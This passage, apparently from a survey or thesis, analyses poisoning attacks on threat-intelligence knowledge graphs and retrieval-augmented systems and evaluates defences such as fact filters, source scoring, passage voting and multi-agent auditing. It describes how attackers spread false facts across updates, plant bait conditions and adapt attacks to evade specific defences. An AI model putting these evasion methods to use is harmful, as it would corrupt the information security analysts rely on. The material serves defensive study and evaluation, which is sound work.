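False facts are so rare in a large graph that even an accurate filter removes more true facts than false ones. Suppose that 100 of the 996,000 facts in the threat graph are false, and that a filter catches 90% of false facts and wrongly removes 1% of true ones. It would remove 90 false facts and about 9,960 true ones. Both rates are hypothetical, and far better than any that Xi and colleagues achieved.

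| | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|
| In the graph | 995,900 | 100 |
| Removed | 9,959 | 90 |
| Kept | 985,941 | 10 |

The filter deletes about 111 true facts for every false one. For at least half of the deleted facts to be false, it could wrongly remove no more than about 0.009% of true facts. People would need about 840 hours to check the deletions at five minutes each.

ROAR's filter is much worse by this measure. Deleting 30% of the graph removes nearly 299,000 facts to find at most 100. The strict filter in the Scorpius tests on medical papers also discarded many true links.

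Screening facts as they arrive changes the share of stopped facts that are false. If all 100 false facts come in one update of 2,000, the same invented filter stops 90 of them and only 19 true ones, so 83% of the facts it stops are false. An attacker can respond by spreading the false facts over 50 updates. The filter then stops about 1.8 of the two false facts in each update, along with 20 true ones. An analyst can still review 22 facts per update, and holding a fact for review does less damage than deleting it.

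The example also assumes that everything the attacker didn't add is true. Dasgupta and colleagues report that in their group's earlier work, the accuracy of relation extraction from open-source text was as low as 50% for some relations. In such a graph, many of the deleted facts would be extraction errors, so the filter might be useful even without an attack.

### Scoring the source

*Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* describes a reputation score for security posts on Reddit. The UMBC researchers collected 14,500 posts and had graduate students label a sample of 2,000 as credible or not. They kept the 1,206 on which the students agreed well enough, and the students had labelled 953 of those credible. One part of the classifier uses the security terms in a post, and the other uses details such as its length, votes, the trust rating of any site it links to,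 and the author's Reddit history.

On a test set with equal numbers of credible and non-credible posts, the classifier was right 71.5% of the time. It accepted 69% of the credible posts and rejected 74% of the others. But 79% of posts in the labelled sample were credible, and with that mix, about six in ten of the posts it rejected would be credible.

A team that records where each fact came from can reassess it later, which it can't do with a post it has rejected and discarded. Mitra, Piplai and colleagues added this information to the graph itself in *Combating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence using Provenance in Cybersecurity Knowledge Graphs*. Their system records each report's web address, publisher, author, country, date and type. It then scores the source, based partly on how often the publisher and author already appear in the graph and partly on fixed weights of 0.7 for a detailed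 incident report and 0.3 for a blog.

One especially useful relation in their design records that one report derives from another. In the Brickerbot case, it could show that the US government alert drew on Radware's report.

However, the system attaches sources to entities instead of facts. Suppose a reliable report and a fake blog both mention Mirai and the vendor patch, but only the blog calls the patch a remedy. The graph then links both entities to both sources, and an analyst can't tell from those links which source called the patch a remedy. Attaching the source to each triple would solve this.

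Mitra and colleagues demonstrated the system on two reports by the security firm Lookout, with queries such as which malware appears in incident reports. They didn't test whether the scores separate fake reports from genuine ones. They estimated the weights themselves, and counting appearances could reward an attacker who publishes often.

### Comparing a report with other reports

A system can also check a claim against other reports of the same attack. *KGV* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) automates this comparison with a language model. The model picks out who carried out the attack, how and when, and splits these points into separate claims. It then searches for evidence in a graph whose nodes are paragraphs from trusted reports. The graph links paragraphs that are adjacent, share keywords or have similar meanings.

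To test the system, Wu and colleagues collected 1,000 threat reports in 200 groups of five. In each group, the system judged one report using the other four. They report an F1 score 5.7% better than those of earlier fact-checking methods. Using paragraphs instead of entities as nodes also cut response time by 46.7%.

The test conditions favour the system. The system has four reliable reports about the same type of attack, which a team rarely has in the first days of a new threat. Wu and colleagues also removed the false samples from the reference graph to make sure its contents were correct. If an attacker had poisoned that graph first, the system could approve a false report because it agreed with an earlier false one.

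Missing support is also weak evidence that a claim is false. In one of the paper's examples, the graph contains evidence that phishing is used to steal sensitive information. Wu and colleagues treat this as support for the claim that the group APT28 steals information by phishing, but not for the claim that it does so by social engineering. Phishing is a form of social engineering, so a system that followed the example would mark a true claim as unsupported.

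### When a trusted source is wrong and a new one is right

In 2013, attackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell 145 points in two minutes. The UMBC paper on Reddit posts cites this as an example of poisoning, but it is also a hard case for the paper's own method. The account was old, active and widely trusted, so the false message would have received a high score based on its author's history.

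Olympic Destroyer was a harder case still, because the security firms' own researchers sincerely published mistaken attributions, and nobody had broken into the firms' accounts. The system of Mitra and colleagues would probably have given those reports good scores at the time. It would also have recorded who made each claim, which would help a team find and correct the affected facts afterwards. KGV might detect that the firms named different culprits. But if its reference graph already contained the mistaken reports, it might find no support for the first report that named the right culprit.

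Suppose an unknown researcher is the first to discover that a new version of Mirai survives a reboot. The claim fits badly with what the graph records about Mirai. The researcher's account is new, which also counts against the claim, since the Reddit study found that older posts and more active authors tended to be credible. The report is a blog post, so it starts with the lower weight of 0.3, and no other report confirms it. An attacker's invented report would get much the same scores. The researcher could prove the claim by publishing a sample of the malware that others can run. Until then, the team would do better to store the claim as unconfirmed than to delete it.

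### Checking against official values

A defence for building regulations, proposed by He, includes a layer that checks facts against a table of official values, without relying on fit or reputation. The table holds 145 values, such as minimum widths, extracted from the regulations. Each row has a subject, a relation, a comparison, a value and a unit. When the system assembles facts for an answer, this layer deletes any that contradict the table.

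He tested this layer alone and together with the source filter and the answer check. The source filter also compares each document with a stored fingerprint of the approved file, and the answer check withholds an answer unless the cited evidence supports every sentence. The version of GRAGPoison targeted 72 questions with false text in the index, but not the other 78. The table counts refusals as wrong answers.

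| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Attacked questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Official values | 16.7% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Source filter and official values | 1.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |

With all three layers, no attack succeeded, but the system answered only 16.7% of the attacked questions correctly because it refused most of them.

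The official values made no measurable difference, as the small changes in the table are within the variation between repeated runs without any defence. The values covered only about half of the questions. Even there, the attacker could often get round them by writing that a different rule applied, without giving a number that could be checked against the official values. The layer also deleted facts but left the passages they came from, so the language model could still read the false text.

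He also wrote attacks designed to evade each layer. The attack on the official-values layer moved the false number to a quantity outside the table, but a suitable quantity was found for only 32 of the 72 questions. None of these attacks did better than the original. When all the layers were active, the source filter kept every planted passage away from the model, so those results provide little evidence about the other two layers.

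The source filter did best, but it let through text from a document that wasn't on the approved list. In a test of 20 questions that depend on a real 2026 amendment, the system answered 17 correctly when the amendment was in the index but not on the approved list, 16 when it was also on the list, and only three when it wasn't in the index. The unapproved amendment's wording still reached the model through the graph's descriptions, a route that planted text could also use. Closing that route would probably also block most of the correct answers until somebody approved the amendment.

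### Could CVE and ATT&CK play the same role?

Some vulnerability data would suit this kind of check well. An NVD record that lists all firmware before version 2.3 as affected already contains a subject, a comparison and a value. Checking the fake record by Ranade and colleagues against it could expose the wrong version number, and checking the flaw's recorded effect could expose the false claim about extra privileges.

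The check is much weaker for facts about what malware does. No official record states that the other botnet does *not* target BusyBox, so (BusyBox, target-by, other botnet) does not contradict any record. Neither would many of the links that ROAR could add. A group's ATT&CK entry can confirm that the group uses a technique, but a technique missing from the entry may not have been reported yet. Gaps in the NVD are even harder to interpret because of its backlog.

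A team could reject every fact that the official sources don't confirm, but it would then lose the early warnings it reads blogs and tweets to get. If it rejects only facts that directly contradict those sources, many false facts will get through. It also has to allow for errors in the official data, such as MITRE's inaccurate publication times and outdated NVD records.

The official sources are more useful for protecting the part of the graph that the team copied from them. Xi and colleagues built their whole threat graph from such sources, so comparing it with a fresh copy would have exposed all 100 inserted facts, without anyone having to judge whether they were plausible. This check works only if the sources are sound, and it can't cover facts that the team extracted from other reports.

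### Resolving conflicts before a fact enters the graph

He concludes that organisations should check documents before indexing them. He cites a 2026 preprint, *Write-Time Conflict Governance*, whose protocol uses date and confidence to settle conflicts between relations before the relations enter the graph. An attacker can easily abuse both criteria by giving a false report the latest date and writing it with complete confidence.

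Related work on the stored memory of language-model agents treats these signals more carefully. *MemTxn* (2026) uses a newest-wins rule in one of its tests, but states that the rule "does not establish semantic truth". *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) resolves conflicts by weight of evidence instead of date. Its method records each writer's stated confidence but never uses it to choose a winner, and it leaves the conflict unresolved when the evidence is nearly equal. To work against fake threat reports, such a method would still need information about which reports copied one another.

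To detect conflicts, *TOKI* (2026) treats two facts as contradictory if they have the same first entity and relation, but different second entities and overlapping periods of validity. In its example, one record lists Alice as taking penicillin since March, and a later one lists her medication as amoxicillin. The system keeps one fact as current and moves the other to an audit record, from which users can recover it.

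This definition works for a relation that allows only one value at a time, such as the current version of a program. It works badly for remedies, because it would count (Mirai, mitigate-by, credential reset) and (Mirai, mitigate-by, vendor patch) as a contradiction, although malware can have two good remedies. A threat graph would need a list of the relations the rule applies to, and that list would exclude mitigate-by and target-by, which matter most to the BusyBox question.

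*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lets a person decide how to handle conflicting passages. Before storing a new passage, the system finds up to 30 similar ones and asks a language model whether any from other documents conflict with it. It flags conflicts even when the model's confidence is fairly low, because an extra decision for the user is better than an unnoticed contradiction. The user can keep either passage, replace them, or keep both with a label marking the disagreement. For the unknown researcher's report on Mirai, keeping both would preserve the warning without presenting it as settled.

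A team can also limit who may change which facts. *Quipu* (2026), a design for a knowledge graph store, checks the writer's permissions before it saves anything. When one user or program acts on behalf of another, it may change only what both have permission to change. A program that reads blogs could then be allowed to add facts to a section for unconfirmed reports but not to alter the links copied from the NVD. This would limit the damage from a stolen account or a compromised program, though the program could still copy false claims from a blog post into the unconfirmed section.

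## Defences at query time

Checks on the graph miss some false facts and can't remove bait from the question. Other defences are designed to give a good answer even when some facts or conditions are false.

### Training on misleading queries

Xi and colleagues tried to make the system itself harder to mislead. They used ROAR's combined attack to create a misleading version of each training question, and labelled it with the original question's answer. For example, a question about malware that targets BusyBox and launches both PDoS and RCE attacks would appear in training with hardware replacement as its answer.

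The system can learn from this to give less weight to a condition that disagrees with the others. On the small map, the three conditions lead to points at heights 1, 0 and 3.5. Their unweighted mean is 1.5, which ranks credential reset first. If training halved the weight of the RCE condition, the mean would fall to 1.1. Hardware replacement, the right remedy, would then rank first because it would be 1.1 away, while credential reset would be 1.4 away.

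The training weakened chosen-answer attacks, especially when the defender trained on more planted conditions per question than the attacker used. It helped much less against wrong-answer attacks. Xi and colleagues explain that these attacks have more ways to succeed, since any wrong answer will do. The bait can push the query in almost any direction instead of having to pull it toward one chosen answer.

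The training did not help against false facts alone, because the question then contains nothing misleading. False facts move BusyBox itself on the map, so a genuine condition leads to the wrong place.

The method probably also makes answers to ordinary questions worse, because it teaches the system to treat an extra condition as noise, and a third observation may be what distinguishes two pieces of malware. Xi and colleagues measured how much their fact filter harmed ordinary questions, but for this training they plotted only how well the attack worked.

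### Checking each hop

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a mistake in an early step of a chain can misdirect every later step, but its method checks only the claims in the finished response. According to He, the HoG-GRAG defence (Alizadeh Noughabi and co-authors, 2026) instead splits a question into ordered sub-questions, checks each hop for inconsistencies that poisoning could have caused, and prunes the entities and relations involved.

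For the BusyBox question, the first sub-question would be which malware targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks, and the second would be how to mitigate that malware. A check of this kind should detect text like GRAGPoison's, which denies the true fact, because both versions appear at the same hop. The system then has to resolve the conflict, and the attacker has presented the false version as more recent. ROAR's false facts are harder to detect because they don't deny any true fact. For example, (BusyBox, target-by, other botnet) only adds another piece of malware to the list.

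Hop-by-hop checking might work better against bait, because a strict check would stop and report the conflict if no malware in the graph met every condition. Someone would still have to decide whether the question was misleading or the graph was out of date.

Pruning mistakes add up over several hops. If a check wrongly removed 5% of true facts, it would keep all three facts behind the BusyBox answer only 86% of the time. Tang and colleagues suggest keeping alternative paths to the same evidence so the system can recover from a missing link, but they haven't tested this.

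### Isolating sources and taking a vote

When a language model reads ten passages together and one is false, it can base its answer on the false one. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the system can take a vote among the retrieved passages. Suppose it retrieves ten passages, and one malicious passage has pushed out the lowest-ranked honest one. Of the nine honest passages, five support credential reset, three support the vendor patch, and one gives no answer. The malicious passage can add only one vote, so credential reset wins by at least five to four, whatever the attacker writes. If credential reset led by only one vote among the honest passages, the attacker could force a tie,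 and the correct result would no longer be guaranteed. In general, the leading answer's margin among the honest passages must be larger than the number of malicious passages.

Answers in free text are harder to count, because "credential reset" and "change the password" mean the same thing. RobustRAG can extract keywords from each answer and count how many answers contain each one. With its standard settings and ten answers, it keeps only keywords that appear in at least two, and the model writes the final answer from those alone. A single malicious passage therefore can't introduce a remedy that no other passage's answer mentions. A second method adds up each possible next word's probability across the separate answers, so one passage can shift any total by at most one.

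Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of several sets, with one malicious passage in ten. They could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of the multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of the short-answer ones. These minimums hold even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Accuracy without an attack hardly fell in most tests. The models were small and are now old, but the counting argument doesn't depend on the model.

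The guarantee weakens as the number of malicious passages grows, and disappears when they make up half of those retrieved. Some attacks on text retrieval plant five passages per question, which reaches that limit if the system retrieves ten passages and all five are among them. Answers about a new threat are especially vulnerable because few genuine reports about it exist. Repetition can also distort the vote, since Radware's report on Brickerbot and the government alert based on it would count as two votes.

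### Answers that need several sources

Isolation works worst for the questions that graphs are supposed to help with, those that need facts from more than one report. If one report connects Mirai to BusyBox and another names the remedy, a model that reads only one of them should abstain. A planted passage can contain both the question and a false remedy, so the false remedy may receive the only vote.

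Putting several passages in each group helps only partly. If the two reports fall at random among ten passages, they land in the same group one time in nine with groups of two, and four times in nine with groups of five. But groups of five leave only two groups, so one malicious passage can control half the vote.

Xiang and colleagues tested only single-hop questions. For multi-hop questions, they suggest splitting the question and voting on each part. The guarantee would then have to hold at every step. If it held for 38% of questions at each of two steps, and the steps were independent, it would hold at both steps for only 14% of questions.

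*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) takes the vote over a graph instead of passages. It draws many random subgraphs, keeping each fact with probability p, predicts a missing link from each subgraph, and returns the most common answer. If the winner has a share s of the votes, the theorem says that the result withstands changes to this many facts:

log(s / (1 − s)) / (2 · |log(1 − p)|)

With s = 0.9 and p = 0.5, this gives 1.6, so the system should tolerate one false fact. But half of the subgraphs would contain that fact, and in the worst case they would all vote for the attacker's answer. Of the other half, 90% would still vote for the right one, which is only 45% of the total. The theorem therefore promises too much for added facts. The condition that does follow from this sampling is

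s · (1 − p)ⁿ > 1/2

where n is the number of false facts. To withstand ROAR's 100 false facts with s = 0.9, each subgraph could keep no more than about 0.6% of the graph. Even with half of the facts kept, all three links behind the BusyBox answer would survive together in only one subgraph in eight.

### Keeping the documents from the model that answers

A model can notice a contradiction and still act on the false claim. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told a model to check retrieved passages for contradictions. This reduced attack success only from 34% to 24%, and the model sometimes endorsed the false claim after pointing out the conflict in its reasoning.

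Their own system therefore divides the work among four language-model agents:

1. The Extractor reads the documents and reduces them to short claims, much like the facts of a knowledge graph.
2. The Auditor gives each claim a risk score and rejects it if the score is above 0.65.
3. The Gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
4. The Synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims and never sees the documents.

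The risk score is

risk = influence × (1 − support)

Influence measures how much the answer changes when the claim is removed. Support is the share of claims about the same entity, from other documents, that agree with it. A false remedy with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9, so the Auditor rejects it. If a second planted document raises its support to 0.5, the score falls to 0.45 and the claim passes.

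Across five sets of questions, attacks on the system succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG and 27.5% with no defence. Without an attack, the system answered only 60% of questions. It still got about 49% of all questions right, compared with 53% for the undefended system, so it mostly refused questions that the undefended system would have got wrong.

The results were worse when evidence came from several documents. On HotpotQA, whose questions require more than one hop, the system answered only 40%, because the Extractor reads each document separately and can't connect them. Planted documents that supported one another got through all the checks 63.3% of the time. The 2.1% is also less stable than it looks, since attack success on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, was 2.0% in one sample of questions and 26.5% in another.

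### Five defences against one planted document

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five defences under the same conditions. Its own attack plants one document of at most 100 words, which names the right answer but presents it as an old mistake. The paper also ran four earlier single-document attacks. The system retrieved five documents for each question.

The table averages attack success, in percent, over the five attacks and six models. Natural Questions and MS MARCO consist mostly of single-hop questions.

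| Defence | What it does | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Highest single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70 | 73 | 63 | 99 |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question | 65 | 73 | 55 | 99 |
| TrustRAG | Removes passages that conflict with other passages or the model's own knowledge | 51 | 61 | 46 | 87 |
| AstuteRAG | Has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge | 37 | 40 | 33 | 86 |
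| InstructRAG | Tells the model to be sceptical | 36 | 43 | 35 | 92 |
| RobustRAG | Isolates passages and votes | 15 | 30 | 11 | 44 |

RobustRAG did best, as expected with one false document among five. Its failure rate on HotpotQA was at least twice that on the other datasets, even though the rates without a defence were similar. This fits the argument that isolation works less well when evidence is spread over several documents. The scoring may also have added to the difference. It counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. HotpotQA also includes yes-or-no questions, and if any were in the sample, a plain text match could find "no" inside "I don't know".

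AstuteRAG's success depended heavily on the model. With GPT-5.2, no attack succeeded more than 12% of the time. With DeepSeek-V4-flash on Natural Questions, the DenialRAG attack succeeded 60% of the time without AstuteRAG and 62% with it. Even a model with excellent general knowledge would have little to compare a report against if the malware appeared after the model was trained.

### What the analyst can check

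An analyst who suspects bait can drop one condition at a time and see whether the top answer changes. On the small map, the question with the planted RCE condition gives these results:

| Conditions in the question | Top remedy |
|---|---|
| BusyBox, PDoS, RCE | Credential reset |
| BusyBox, PDoS | Hardware replacement |
| BusyBox, RCE | Credential reset |
| PDoS, RCE | Credential reset |

The answer changes only when the analyst drops the RCE condition, so the analyst should examine that observation more closely. But a change doesn't prove that a condition is bait, because dropping the DDoS condition from the question about BusyBox and DDoS attacks, which contains no bait, also changes the top remedy.

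The check can also miss planted conditions if ROAR attaches two of them to a question. If both carry as much weight as the RCE condition, removing either one still leaves credential reset in first place. To catch them, the analyst would have to drop conditions in pairs, which takes six more queries for a question with four conditions.

Researchers have tested similar checks on other parts of these systems. *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (2019) removes facts near a predicted link to find the one that matters most. RAGuard, a 2026 defence discussed in He's thesis, removes each retrieved document in turn and flags any whose absence changes the answer. Nobody seems to have published a test of dropping conditions from questions that ROAR has attacked.

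Showing the path behind an answer could also help. With the RCE bait, the path to credential reset runs through the malware Miori. An analyst whose devices are permanently disabled could see that the graph doesn't record Miori causing that damage. Xi and colleagues expect ROAR to fail against systems doing a related task, finding a path between two given entities, because the attacker would need to know the path to interfere with it. They didn't test this, or whether analysts shown a path would notice the problem. Systems that represent the whole query as a box have no path to show.

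Abstaining is the best tested of these options, but it left many questions unanswered in the tests by Yu and colleagues and by He. A refusal may also be of little help in telling whether an attack took place. In He's main experiment, the answer check never found that the evidence contradicted an answer, only that it couldn't confirm one. Refusing can even help an attacker who just wants to keep the right remedy from the analyst.

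Users cannot rely on the wording of an answer in place of these checks. When He poisoned the building-rules system, its accuracy fell by 21.6 points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points.

### Attackers who know the defence

In the DenialRAG tests, the attacker didn't know which defence was in use. A real attacker can read about a published defence, build a copy and adjust the attack until it works. The damage measured with a fixed attack is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could do.

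Defences for image classifiers and similar models have repeatedly failed against attacks adapted to them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods by tailoring an attack to each. Athalye and colleagues then found that seven of nine defences accepted at one conference only hid the information that standard attacks use. Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 more defences. *TriShieldRAG* describes the same weakness in a retrieval defence that relied entirely on one indicator, which an attacker could reduce to zero by leaving out a formatting choice.

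Tailored attacks have also weakened other retrieval defences. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) proposes a filter that removes passages receiving an unusual share of the model's attention. Attacks designed to evade the filter succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most, more often than existing attacks did. The test used only 20 questions from each question set, chosen mainly because earlier attacks had worked on them, and the tailored attacks took a lot of computing time.

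RobustRAG is vulnerable to an attacker who plants more text. In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), an attacker planted twice as many passages, made them less alike, and succeeded against RobustRAG 76% of the time. The attack succeeded as little as 5% of the time against the paper's own defence, but the same researchers designed both the defence and the attack. The result doesn't contradict RobustRAG's guarantee, which covers every possible wording but only a limited number of malicious passages.

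Adapting an attack to evade a defence can make it less harmful. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) checks for contradictions between documents and favours the more reliable ones. An attack adapted to this defence evaded the contradiction check more often, but it also did less damage to an undefended system.

Nobody seems to have tested ROAR against a defender in this way, though some adaptations are obvious. An attacker who expects the analyst to drop one condition can plant two that point to the same remedy. If the defender trains on misleading queries, the attacker can plant more conditions than the defender used in training. Xi and colleagues' results show that the training helps less in that case.
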